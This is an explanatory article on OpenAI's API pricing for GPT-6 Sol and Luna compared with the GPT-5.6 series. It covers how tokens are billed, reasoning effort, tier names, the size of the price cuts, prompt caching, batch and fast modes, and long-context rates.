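# GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna API prices compared with the GPT-5.6 series

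## How OpenAI charges for its models, and what Sol, Terra and Luna are

OpenAI released two language models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September 2026. GPT-6 Sol costs developers $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI said both are 50% cheaper than the Sol and Luna models in its previous series, GPT-5.6. A company spokesperson confirmed that the new rates are permanent, according to Franzen (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*.

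These prices are for the API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's program send requests to a model and get answers back without anyone typing into a chat window. Each request contains some text and the name of a model (`gpt-6-sol` or `gpt-6-luna` for the new pair), and OpenAI charges the developer's account for it. A firm that uses a model to sort its incoming mail, or builds a coding tool on top of one, pays for what it uses through the API.

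### Tokens and the bill

OpenAI charges by the token, the unit of text that models read and write. A token is often only part of a word. As a rule of thumb, an English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. A pair of rates is commonly written with the input rate before the output rate, as in $2/$10. The list price is the published standard rate.

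Input is everything the program sends, including instructions, documents and the earlier part of a conversation. Output is everything the model generates. A request to summarize a long report has a lot of input and little output, while a request for an essay from a one-line prompt has the reverse, so a single blended price would overcharge one kind of customer and undercharge the other. Across the GPT-6 models on sale in September, output costs five times as much as input. The usual explanation for output costing more is that a model can process all the input tokens in parallel but generates output one token at a time, each depending on those before it.

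Some input qualifies for a third, lower rate. If a program sends text that OpenAI has recently processed and still holds in storage, that text counts as cached input, and GPT-6 Sol's rate for it is $0.20 per million tokens, a tenth of the ordinary input rate. OpenAI sets out the resulting sum in its rate card for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organizations, and the same arithmetic gives the basic token charge in the API:

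cost = input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate

Each rate is the list price divided by a million. "Input tokens" here means input that did not come from the cache, but the API reports a total that includes cached tokens. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the response also lists cached tokens separately. A developer has to subtract them from the total before applying the formula.

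Suppose a program asks GPT-6 Sol to answer a customer's email. It sends 4,000 tokens of standing instructions, already in the cache from an earlier request, and 2,000 new tokens containing the email. The model generates 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 300-token reply.

| Part of the request | Tokens | Rate per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000 | $2.00 | $0.0040 |
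| Cached input | 4,000 | $0.20 | $0.0008 |
| Hidden reasoning (output) | 3,000 | $10.00 | $0.0300 |
| Visible reply (output) | 300 | $10.00 | $0.0030 |
| Total | 9,300 | | $0.0378 |

The request costs a little under four cents, or $37.80 per thousand requests. Storing new input in the cache or sending a very long input would add to this. With the same token counts, GPT-6 Luna would cost $1.89 per thousand requests, because each of its three rates is a twentieth of Sol's. The reasoning, which neither the customer nor the developer sees, makes up 79% of the bill, while the reply the customer reads makes up 8%.

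### Reasoning effort

Before they answer, current models generate text in which they break a problem down and try out approaches to it. In its developer documentation, OpenAI calls the units of this text reasoning tokens and says that it bills them at the output price, although the API does not show them. Their number can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Each response comes with an exact count, so developers can see how many they paid for.

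The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does. Its values are `none`, `minimal`, `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` (extra high) and `max`, but not every model accepts all of them. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger model, does not accept `none`. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use `medium` unless the developer chooses another value. At any level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on hard ones. The setting does not change the price per token. OpenAI notes in the Enterprise rate card that higher effort can raise the total cost only by changing how many tokens the model uses.

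If the email above had needed 500 reasoning tokens, the request would have cost about 1.3 cents. With 20,000, it would have cost about 21 cents, sixteen times as much, at the same list price. Halving the list price therefore halves the bill only if the new model uses about as many tokens as the old one. If the new model generated twice as much output for the same job, that output would cost the same as before.

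The news summary *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that several of the benchmark results OpenAI put forward for GPT-6 Sol came from runs at the xhigh or max setting. The default is medium, where the token price is the same but the bill will usually be smaller and the results may well be weaker. OpenAI advises developers to use xhigh only where their own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the extra time and cost.

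Developers can limit spending with the `max_output_tokens` parameter, which caps reasoning and the visible answer together. If the cap is too low, the model may reach it while still reasoning, and the developer then pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no answer. OpenAI suggests that newcomers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output. Those 25,000 tokens would cost 25 cents on GPT-6 Sol and 1.25 cents on GPT-6 Luna. A separate "pro" mode makes the model do more work on a hard task, and OpenAI charges for all of that work at the model's standard token rates.

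### The tier names

OpenAI introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna (Latin for sun, earth and moon) in June 2026, when it previewed GPT-5.6. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says that the number gives a model's generation, while the three names stand for "durable capability tiers" that can advance at their own pace, so it could release a new Sol without a new Luna. Sol was the flagship, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet. Terra was a balanced model for everyday work, and Luna was the fast and cheap one.

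Before OpenAI introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna, GPT-5 families had a main model with no suffix, such as GPT-5.4, and smaller versions with "mini" or "nano" after the number. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* matches Sol roughly to the old model without a suffix, and API requests for `gpt-5.6` go to Sol. The companion page, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, matches Luna to nano.

In early September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10/$50, adding a name that was not in the June scheme. Astra became the top tier, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes it as the company's most capable model, for the most demanding work. When GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, Franzen called them "mid-priced and lower tier models". OpenAI released no Terra model that month. The Terra name returned only later, with GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, which announced Sol's first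 upgrade, still showed a line-up of Astra, Sol and Luna.

| Place in the line-up | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | GPT-6, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sol | Astra |
| Middle | Terra | Sol |
| Cheapest | Luna | Luna |

Comparing the two Luna models therefore means comparing the cheapest model in each series. But GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship and GPT-6 Sol is a middle tier, so the choice of which models to compare affects the answer a good deal. By place in the line-up, GPT-6 Sol succeeds GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI's *Pricing* listed at $2/$12 just before the release. By that comparison, the input price stayed the same and the output price fell by a sixth. The top model became more expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, treated GPT-5.6 Sol as Astra's predecessor and put Astra's token prices at 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol at the time.

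There is still a reasonable case for comparing the models by name. GPT-6 Sol improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in benchmarks, as Franzen noted, so a developer using the older Sol can switch to the newer one, pay half as much per token and expect better results on the whole. That developer is no worse off because OpenAI now also offers a stronger model. The labels in ChatGPT also support the comparison, since OpenAI uses GPT-6 Sol for the option called "GPT-6" and Astra for "GPT-6 Pro". Previous generations also had expensive pro models, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost six times as much per token as GPT-5.5. One could argue that Astra filled the pro slot and Sol stayed where it was.

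For API buyers, though, Sol did move down a place, judging by OpenAI's advice to developers. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Models* page told anyone unsure where to start to use GPT-5.6 Sol, "our flagship model for complex reasoning and coding". By November it advised starting with the newest Astra for most reasoning work, and considering Terra or Luna to spend less. A company gives that sort of advice about its main model rather than an expensive extra. Comparing prices by name is still fair for a customer switching from one Sol to the next, but it does not measure how the price of OpenAI's best model changed.

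### What each model is for

The recommended uses fit the new order. In September, according to Franzen, OpenAI recommended Sol for complex work that developers and office workers do repeatedly: building software features, reviewing code, debugging and analyzing data. It recommended Luna for large volumes of tightly defined jobs, such as summarizing documents, extracting facts from them or answering simple questions. Astra remained the model for the hardest projects, including difficult scientific and mathematical problems.

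Astra costs five times as much per token as Sol, and Sol costs twenty times as much as Luna, so moving a job from Sol to Luna saves a larger proportion than moving it from Astra to Sol. This matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many requests. Franzen argues that the economics of agents depend on how many requests a workflow makes, how much earlier text it sends again each time, and whether every step needs a top model. A developer might use Luna to extract the relevant passages from a thousand documents and use Sol only for the analysis.

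Sol has kept its middle position beyond GPT-6. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Sol alongside GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, again with Astra as the model for demanding projects.

### API prices and ChatGPT subscriptions

These rates are for the API, not for ChatGPT subscriptions. Subscribers to plans such as Plus or Pro pay a fixed fee for an allowance of use. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better*, described the pair to a general audience as "far more affordable", but the price cut applied to the API. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu users could use both models from 22 September in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks. Users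 on the free and Go plans could use Luna in the desktop app.

An API price cut can still help subscribers indirectly if their usage allowance also lasts longer. When OpenAI lowered the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, it also reduced how much their use in Codex and ChatGPT Work counted against paid plans. The later promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol did not change included usage or the weekly limits, according to OpenAI's Enterprise rate card.

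ChatGPT enterprise customers on token-based contracts pay the same standard $2/$10 for GPT-6 Sol, before any discount in their agreement. Codex users can either sign in with a ChatGPT account and draw on their plan, or connect their own API key and pay API prices.

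## How large the price cut is, and against which GPT-5.6 price

OpenAI had already cut the price of every GPT-5.6 model once before it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone from $5/$30 in June to $4/$20, and GPT-5.6 Luna from $1/$6 to $0.20/$1.20. The new models' prices are 50% lower than those reduced prices, or slightly more than 50% lower for Luna's output. Compared with the June prices, the cuts range from 60% to 92%.

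### List prices from June to November

OpenAI previewed the GPT-5.6 series on 26 June 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the announcement's launch prices of $5/$30 for Sol, $2.50/$15 for Terra and $1/$6 for Luna. At first only a small group of partners could use the models, because the US government had asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview.

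The first cuts came on 30 July, just under five weeks after the preview. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI was lowering Luna's price by roughly 80% and Terra's by 20%, and leaving Sol's unchanged. Sol's cut followed on 21 August. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), a notice to Amazon cloud customers who use OpenAI's models, reported a cut of 20% on input and 33.3% on output. AWS called the new rate promotional and said it would last "at least through November 21, 2026".

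OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Astra, which Willison covered on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna less than three weeks later. The table gives each standard list price and the date OpenAI launched the model or changed its price.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | Preview |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15.00 | Preview |
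| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | Preview |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $12.00 | Price cut |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | Price cut |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | Promotion |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | Launch |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | Launch |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | Launch |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | Launch |
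| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | Launch |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | Launch |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | Launch |

Old GPT-5.6 prices are easy to lose track of because OpenAI changed them while keeping the same model names. *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026) announced the August cut on OpenAI's developer forum. One developer replied that the changes were "a bit of annoyance", complaining that OpenAI replaces its price tables without keeping the old ones, so anyone who has built a cost calculator must notice each change and edit the figures by hand.

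### The cut from each starting price

The percentage cut is 1 − (new price ÷ old price), worked out separately for input and output.

| New model | Compared with | Old price | Cut on input | Cut on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, August promotion | $4/$20 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol at launch | $5/$30 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna from 30 July | $0.20/$1.20 | 50% | 58% |
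| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1/$6 | 90% | 92% |

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* reports that the company said it was halving both prices "compared with their GPT-5.6 promotional pricing". This is exactly right for Sol but slightly understates the cut for Luna, since half of Luna's old output price would have been $0.60 and OpenAI charges $0.50. The word "promotional" fits only Sol, because OpenAI gave no end date for Luna's July price.

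Press reports differed in how much pricing detail they gave. Franzen listed the GPT-5.6 prices then in force and calculated the 58.3% cut in Luna's output price. Gangwar wrote that both GPT-6 models were 50% cheaper to use than GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, but didn't give the old prices. A reader who remembered the June prices could have concluded that GPT-6 Sol costs $2.50/$15 and GPT-6 Luna $0.50/$3, well above what OpenAI charges.

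Output prices fell further than input prices in three of the four comparisons because OpenAI changed the ratio between them. Output cost six times as much as input on every GPT-5.6 model at launch, and it costs five times as much on the GPT-6 models. If the input price halves and the ratio falls from six to five, the new output price is 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12 of the old one, a cut of 58%. The August promotion had already moved GPT-5.6 Sol to the lower ratio, so GPT-6 Sol's input and output prices are both exactly half the promotional ones.

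Luna's input price fell 90% between June and September, from $1.00 to $0.10. An 80% cut in July brought GPT-5.6 Luna down to $0.20, and GPT-6 Luna's input price is half that. It would be misleading to credit GPT-6 Luna with a 90% price cut, because $0.80 of the $0.90 reduction had already happened on the older model.

For Sol, the September release accounts for more of the total price cut. It accounts for $2 of the $3 cut in the input price and $10 of the $20 cut in the output price.

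### What the cuts do to a bill

A real bill combines input and output, so the saving falls somewhere between the two percentages. The customer-service email from the previous section shows where. Assuming the older models would have used the same number of tokens, a thousand such emails would have cost:

| Model line | June 2026 price | Price just before 22 September | GPT-6 price |
|---|---|---|---|
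| Sol | $111.00 | $75.60 | $37.80 |
| Luna | $22.20 | $4.44 | $1.89 |

With Sol, the bill falls by 50% from the promotional price and by 66% from the launch price. With Luna, it falls by 57% and 91% respectively. These savings are close to the cuts in output prices because output makes up most of the cost of this job. A firm that sends long documents and gets short summaries would see savings closer to the cuts in input prices. For Sol compared with the promotional price, the mix of input and output makes no difference because the input, output and cached rates all fell by half.

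Luna has the larger percentage cut, but Sol customers save more money per request. In this example, the September release saves Sol customers $37.80 per thousand emails, nearly 15 times the $2.55 that Luna customers save.

### Which GPT-5.6 Sol price to use

For Luna, the July price is the obvious baseline. It had no end date and had been in force for 54 days by 22 September, while the launch price lasted 34 days, from the preview to the July cut. Many developers had even less time at the launch price because they had to wait for general release.

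The earlier price to use for Sol is harder to choose, because OpenAI had described $4/$20 as temporary. The argument for using it anyway is that customers were paying it. A company that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol on 22 September saw its token rates halve, so a claim of a 60% or 67% cut would have been wrong for that company's bill. OpenAI also used the $4/$20 price in its own comparison, even though a higher price that was only a month old would have made the cut look larger. Companies that advertise discounts usually have a reason to pick the highest earlier price they can defend.

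However, a promotional price is a poor guide to what a customer would have paid over a longer period. Someone budgeting in early September for the following year could count on $4/$20 only until 21 November, and the cautious assumption after that was $5/$30. The GPT-6 rates are permanent. GPT-6 Sol's standing price is 60% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's on input and 67% lower on output.

Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. The 50% cut is measured against the promotional price, which was in effect until the day of the release. The larger cut is measured against $5/$30 and is more useful to a company that had been planning around the price after the promotion, though it assumes that OpenAI would have returned to that price. In August, one developer on the forum thought a return to the old price was the logical expectation but pointed out that OpenAI might release another model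 by November. Another thought the discount might stay. The new model was released a month after that exchange.

Some customers had paid less than the promotional price. *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price* (Zheng, 2026) announced that Vercel, which resells access to AI models through its AI Gateway, was applying a 50% discount to GPT-5.6 Sol through 18 September. That made its price $2/$10, the same as GPT-6 Sol's list price four days after the discount ended. For Vercel customers who had used the offer, GPT-6 Sol was a better model at the same price. The offer was temporary and came from one reseller, so it is not a good general baseline.

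The cut is smaller when measured against GPT-5.4. OpenAI's page for GPT-5.6 Sol lists input prices of $2.50 for GPT-5.4, $5 for GPT-5.5 and $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol under the promotion. GPT-6 Sol's $2 is 60% below GPT-5.5 but only 20% below GPT-5.4. The input price doubled with GPT-5.5, and much of the fall since then reverses that increase. GPT-6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.4, though, so a customer gets more for $2 now than for $2.50 then.

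### "Permanent" prices and the end of the promotion

OpenAI's spokesperson called the GPT-6 rates permanent, which rules out an introductory offer that expires after a few months. That is useful to a company deciding whether to build a product on GPT-6 Sol, but it is not a promise never to change the price. GPT-5.6 Luna's launch price of $1/$6 had no announced end date either, and OpenAI cut it by 80% after 34 days.

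OpenAI's later pricing supports the spokesperson's statement. The next two Sol models kept the $2/$10 rate, so the newest Sol still had that price eight weeks after the September launch. An introductory offer would more likely have ended when a better model arrived.

It is unclear whether OpenAI extended GPT-5.6 Sol's $4/$20 promotion after 21 November or went back to $5/$30. OpenAI had committed to the promotional price through that date, and the words "at least" allowed for an extension. In the thread that VeitB started, a developer asked in August what would follow the three months, and only other forum users offered guesses.

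The answer matters mainly to developers who have stayed on the older model, perhaps to avoid retesting a product. If the promotion continued, they pay twice as much per token as they would with GPT-6 Sol. If it ended, they pay two and a half times as much for input and three times as much for output. The thousand emails above would cost them $75.60 with the promotion or $111.00 without it, compared with $37.80 on GPT-6 Sol. Switching saves money either way, unless the newer model uses far more tokens for the same job.

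### The Terra customer

Developers using GPT-5.6 Terra gained much less from the September price cut. There was no GPT-6 Terra, so they could switch either to GPT-6 Sol, which had the same input price and a 17% lower output price, or to GPT-6 Luna, which was much cheaper but less capable.

The savings from moving to GPT-6 Sol depended on the job. A thousand of the emails would have cost $44.40 on GPT-5.6 Terra and $37.80 on Sol, a saving of 15%, again assuming equal token counts. A job with ten times as much new input as output would have been only about 6% cheaper on Sol. Compared with Terra's June price of $2.50/$15, Sol was 20% cheaper on input and 33% cheaper on output.

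This customer probably benefited mainly from getting a better model at about the same price. A developer who was happy with Terra's quality and wanted a lower bill had reason to be disappointed, because the "50% cheaper" announcement included no model at half Terra's price.

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October at $1/$5. This was 50% below GPT-5.6 Terra's July price on input and 58% below it on output, the same percentages as for Luna. From the June launch price, the cuts were 60% and 67%, the same as for Sol. Terra customers waited nearly five weeks longer for these cuts than Luna and Sol customers did. GPT-6.1 Terra also cost half as much as GPT-6 Sol on both rates, so a developer who had moved from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6 Sol in September had a reason to test Terra again.

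### List prices after the September release

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a week after GPT-6 Sol, at its DevDay event for developers. Schenck (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that it was the first 6.1 model released to the public, since OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior. OpenAI kept Sol's standard rates at $2/$10 and lowered only the rate for cached input. It said the new model nearly matched GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of Astra's price.

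Sol buyers in October therefore got the same price cut from GPT-5.6 as in September, but a better model. The same happened on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, a report for the German technology site Hardwareluxx, Stegmüller noted that Sol kept its existing API prices while Astra became cheaper. The next day, the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai listed the new Sol at $2/$10 from OpenAI directly and through the standard global services of Amazon and Microsoft (*GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed*, 2026).

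GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8/$40, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) on the same site. Both rates were 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, so Astra now cost four times as much per token as Sol instead of five. OpenAI also said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models did better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If so, a customer's bill for Sol could fall even though its list price stayed the same.

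Even after this cut, OpenAI's top model cost 60% more for input and 33% more for output than GPT-5.6 Sol had in June, and twice as much as the top model had during the August promotion. The price of the cheapest tier fell by about 90% between June and November. In June the most expensive of the three models cost five times as much per token as the cheapest, while in November Astra's rates were 80 times the launch price of GPT-6 Luna.

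OpenAI still gave GPT-6 Luna's price as $0.10/$0.50 when it launched GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither that launch nor the one on 17 November included a new Luna model.

The GPT-6.2 prices are from mid-November and may have changed since. OpenAI launched a model at a new price or changed an existing price every month from June to November, so a developer setting a budget in December may want to check the current rates first.

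## From the price list to a bill

The list prices cover a simple case, in which a developer sends new text at normal speed and stores none of it. OpenAI has other rates for storing input, reusing it, sending very long input, and getting the answer sooner or later than usual. OpenAI's pricing page gave these rates in September 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model and service | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output |
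|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, standard | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| Sol, batch or flex | $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| Sol, fast mode | $4.00 | $0.40 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| Sol, long context | $4.00 | $0.40 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Sol, long context, batch or flex | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Sol, long context, fast mode | $8.00 | $0.80 | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| Luna, standard | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
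| Luna, batch or flex | $0.05 | $0.005 | $0.0625 | $0.25 |
| Luna, fast mode | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Luna, long context | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.25 | $0.75 |
| Luna, long context, batch or flex | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.125 | $0.375 |
| Luna, long context, fast mode | $0.40 | $0.04 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

OpenAI adds 10% if a customer wants data processed in a particular region, which brings standard GPT-6 Sol to $2.20/$11. It also adds 10% for its FedRAMP endpoints, which meet US government security rules for cloud services.

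Tools cost extra. A web search costs one cent, plus the tokens for the text it returns. That is minor on Sol, but on Luna one cent buys 100,000 input tokens. A Luna program that searches the web for every document may spend far more on searches than on the model, and the September price cut did not lower the search fee.

### Paying for speed

With batch processing, a developer submits a file of requests, and OpenAI returns the results within 24 hours at half the standard price. Flex offers the same discount but takes requests individually. Its answers are slower than with standard processing, and OpenAI may reject a request when it is busy.

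Fast mode costs twice the standard price. OpenAI introduced it on 30 July to replace Priority Processing, and said it made GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster "with no change in intelligence". GPT-6 Sol in fast mode costs $4/$20, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed during the August promotion, so customers who paid that price could switch to GPT-6 Sol and use fast mode without paying a higher rate.

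OpenAI has since added discounts of 30% on work it can finish within two hours and 40% on work it can finish within eight, according to its release notes for 17 November. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, a directory entry for the newest Sol, confirms that both apply to that model. Batch is still the cheapest option. GPT-6.1 Sol also gained an "ultrafast" mode at six times the standard price, or $12/$60.

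### When caching pays

A model keeps no memory between API requests, so a program has to resend the whole conversation with each new request. Caching makes this cheaper. As the model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token (key-value states) and uses them to process later text. OpenAI can store these results, and if the next prompt begins with the same text, the model only has to process what follows.

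The match must be exact and start at the first token, because each token's results depend on everything before it. A program that puts the current time at the top of its instructions will never get a match. In its caching guide, OpenAI advises putting fixed instructions and reference material first and anything that changes at the end. The stored text must be at least 1,024 tokens long.

OpenAI bills each input token once, at the ordinary, cached or cache-write rate, so the cache-write price replaces the ordinary input price rather than adding to it. Writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary rate, and reading from it costs 0.1 times. Caching text and reusing it once therefore costs 1.35 times the ordinary price of sending it, compared with 2 times for sending it twice without caching. Since the write adds 0.25 and each read saves 0.9, caching saves money on average if the chance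 of reusing the text is above about 28%.

The standard write keeps the text available for at least 30 minutes, and each read restarts the 30 minutes. The current guide also offers a 12-hour lifetime at 2.5 times the ordinary input rate. For 100,000 tokens of reference material on GPT-6 Sol, the total input cost would be:

| Number of requests | No caching | 30-minute write | 12-hour write |
|---|---|---|---|
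| 1 | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.40 | $0.27 | $0.52 |
| 3 | $0.60 | $0.29 | $0.54 |
| 10 | $2.00 | $0.43 | $0.68 |

The 30-minute column applies only if requests are never more than half an hour apart. If every gap were longer, each request would need a new write, and three requests would cost $0.75. The 12-hour write is meant for that situation and saves money from the third request.

### The default setting can cost more than no caching

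By default, OpenAI caches everything up to the end of the latest message. This works well for a conversation, since the next request begins with all of that text. But if a program sends the same instructions with a different document each time, OpenAI stores the instructions and the document as one block, which the next request doesn't match. OpenAI then charges the write rate for the whole prompt again.

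For example, a thousand of the customer-service emails cost $37.80 on GPT-6 Sol with the 4,000 tokens of instructions in the cache. To get that price, the developer has to mark the end of the instructions with an explicit breakpoint, which tells OpenAI where to stop storing. With caching off, the emails would cost $45.00. With the default setting, they would cost $48.00, because OpenAI would bill all 6,000 input tokens as cache writes for each email.

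Developers noticed this soon after GPT-5.6 came out. One asked on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, whether it was an intended limitation or a fault. Earlier models had stored text at regular intervals, so a request could match part of an older prompt without any work by the developer. OpenAI now describes the problem in its guide as common among developers moving to GPT-5.6 or later, and recommends the explicit breakpoint.

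Another developer, in *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, argued that the real input price is 1.25 times the advertised one for any prompt over about a thousand tokens. This is true of one-off prompts under the default setting, where new input on GPT-6 Sol costs $2.50 per million tokens, but not of conversations, where the next request reads the stored text back at a tenth of the ordinary rate. Choosing explicit mode and setting no breakpoints also avoids the extra charge. The developer objected that explicit mode means guessing what a program will need again. That's a fair complaint for an unpredictable agent, but most programmers know which instructions they send every time.

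### What OpenAI changed with GPT-6

GPT-5.6 introduced the write charge, the explicit breakpoints and the 30-minute minimum, as the June announcement that Willison quoted shows. GPT-6 Sol and Luna kept all three. On the day of their release, OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) announced "higher cache hit rates by default". The hit rate is the share of input tokens billed at the cached rate.

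OpenAI also said it now gives the discount whenever a program reuses eligible text within 30 minutes. Unlike the minimum lifetime from June, this rule seems to give customers the discount even when OpenAI fails to reuse its stored results. Those results sit on individual machines, and when traffic is heavy OpenAI may send a request to a machine that doesn't have them. In August, OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) still recommended labelling requests with a cache key to improve their chances of reaching the right machine. The current caching guide tells developers that they no longer need the key for this. It describes the 30 minutes as a rule about who gets the cached price and does not promise that OpenAI will reuse the stored results every time, so OpenAI probably bears the cost when a request goes to the wrong machine.

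The other additions help developers find and prevent cache misses. A dashboard shows hit rates over time, and OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* describes a tool that compares a request with an earlier response to find what changed. Developers can also change the reasoning effort partway through a GPT-6 conversation without losing the cache. Changing the main effort setting instead can alter hidden instructions at the start of the prompt, so nothing after them matches the cache. In a 200,000-token conversation on GPT-6 Sol, the next request would then cost $0.50 in cache writes instead of $0.04 in reads.

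The evidence on hit rates comes from customers OpenAI chose to quote. *OpenAI Rolls Out Better Prompt Caching for GPT-6* (2026), a news summary of the announcement, quotes two of them. Eugene Mikhantyev, an AI engineer, said hit rates in the team's evaluations rose from 83% to 91% in under a week. Mario Rodriguez, chief product officer at GitHub, said its Copilot coding assistant had cut the share of prompt tokens needing fresh processing by more than half over several months.

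Both figures show that developers can raise their hit rates a good deal by changing how they build prompts, but neither measures the improvement in the default. Mikhantyev's team got its gain by switching to explicit breakpoints, which had been available since June, and most of the several months behind GitHub's figure must have come before GPT-6 existed. OpenAI's guide also gives example hit rates of about 70% for a program that grades separate conversations against a fixed set of rules and over 90% for an agent that works through many steps. The grading program's rate is lower because much of each prompt is new.

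### The long-context threshold

If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, roughly 200,000 words, OpenAI doubles the input and cache rates and raises the output rate by half. The higher rates apply to the whole request, as OpenAI states in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, and not only to the tokens above the threshold. Take two requests to GPT-6 Sol that each produce 5,000 output tokens and store nothing in the cache:

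| Input tokens | Input charge | Output charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | $0.54 | $0.050 | $0.59 |
| 280,000 | $1.12 | $0.075 | $1.195 |

The second request has under 4% more input but costs twice as much. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same threshold, and the shorter request would have cost $1.18 on that model during the August promotion. A developer who moved to GPT-6 Sol and let prompts grow slightly past 272,000 tokens would have lost the whole benefit of the price cut.

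Splitting the longer request into two of 140,000 tokens, each with 5,000 output tokens, would keep both under the threshold and reduce the cost to $0.66, but the model could no longer compare material across the two halves. Batch processing would halve the bill to about $0.60 without changing the prompt. In a long conversation, the program can stay under the threshold by replacing earlier messages with a shorter version, which OpenAI calls compaction. The next request may then miss the cache because the text has changed, but it can still cost less if the prompt is much shorter.

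According to OpenAI's Enterprise rate card, the long-context rates don't apply to people who use Codex through a ChatGPT account, and Codex doesn't charge for cache writes either. Developers who use Codex with their own API key still pay the long-context rates.

### A million documents on Luna

Suppose a company wants Luna to summarize a million documents, with 2,000 tokens of input and 200 tokens of output for each. That makes 2 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens.

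| Model and price | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $2,000 | $1,200 | $3,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the July cut | $400 | $240 | $640 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $200 | $100 | $300 |
| GPT-6 Luna, batch | $100 | $50 | $150 |

If the company can wait a day for the results, it pays less than 5% of what the job would have cost at GPT-5.6 launch prices without batch processing.

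These totals assume that the company has turned off default caching. With caching on, OpenAI would bill all the input as cache writes, because each prompt is over the 1,024-token minimum. The standard GPT-6 Luna job would then cost $350, including $50 to store documents that the company never sends again.

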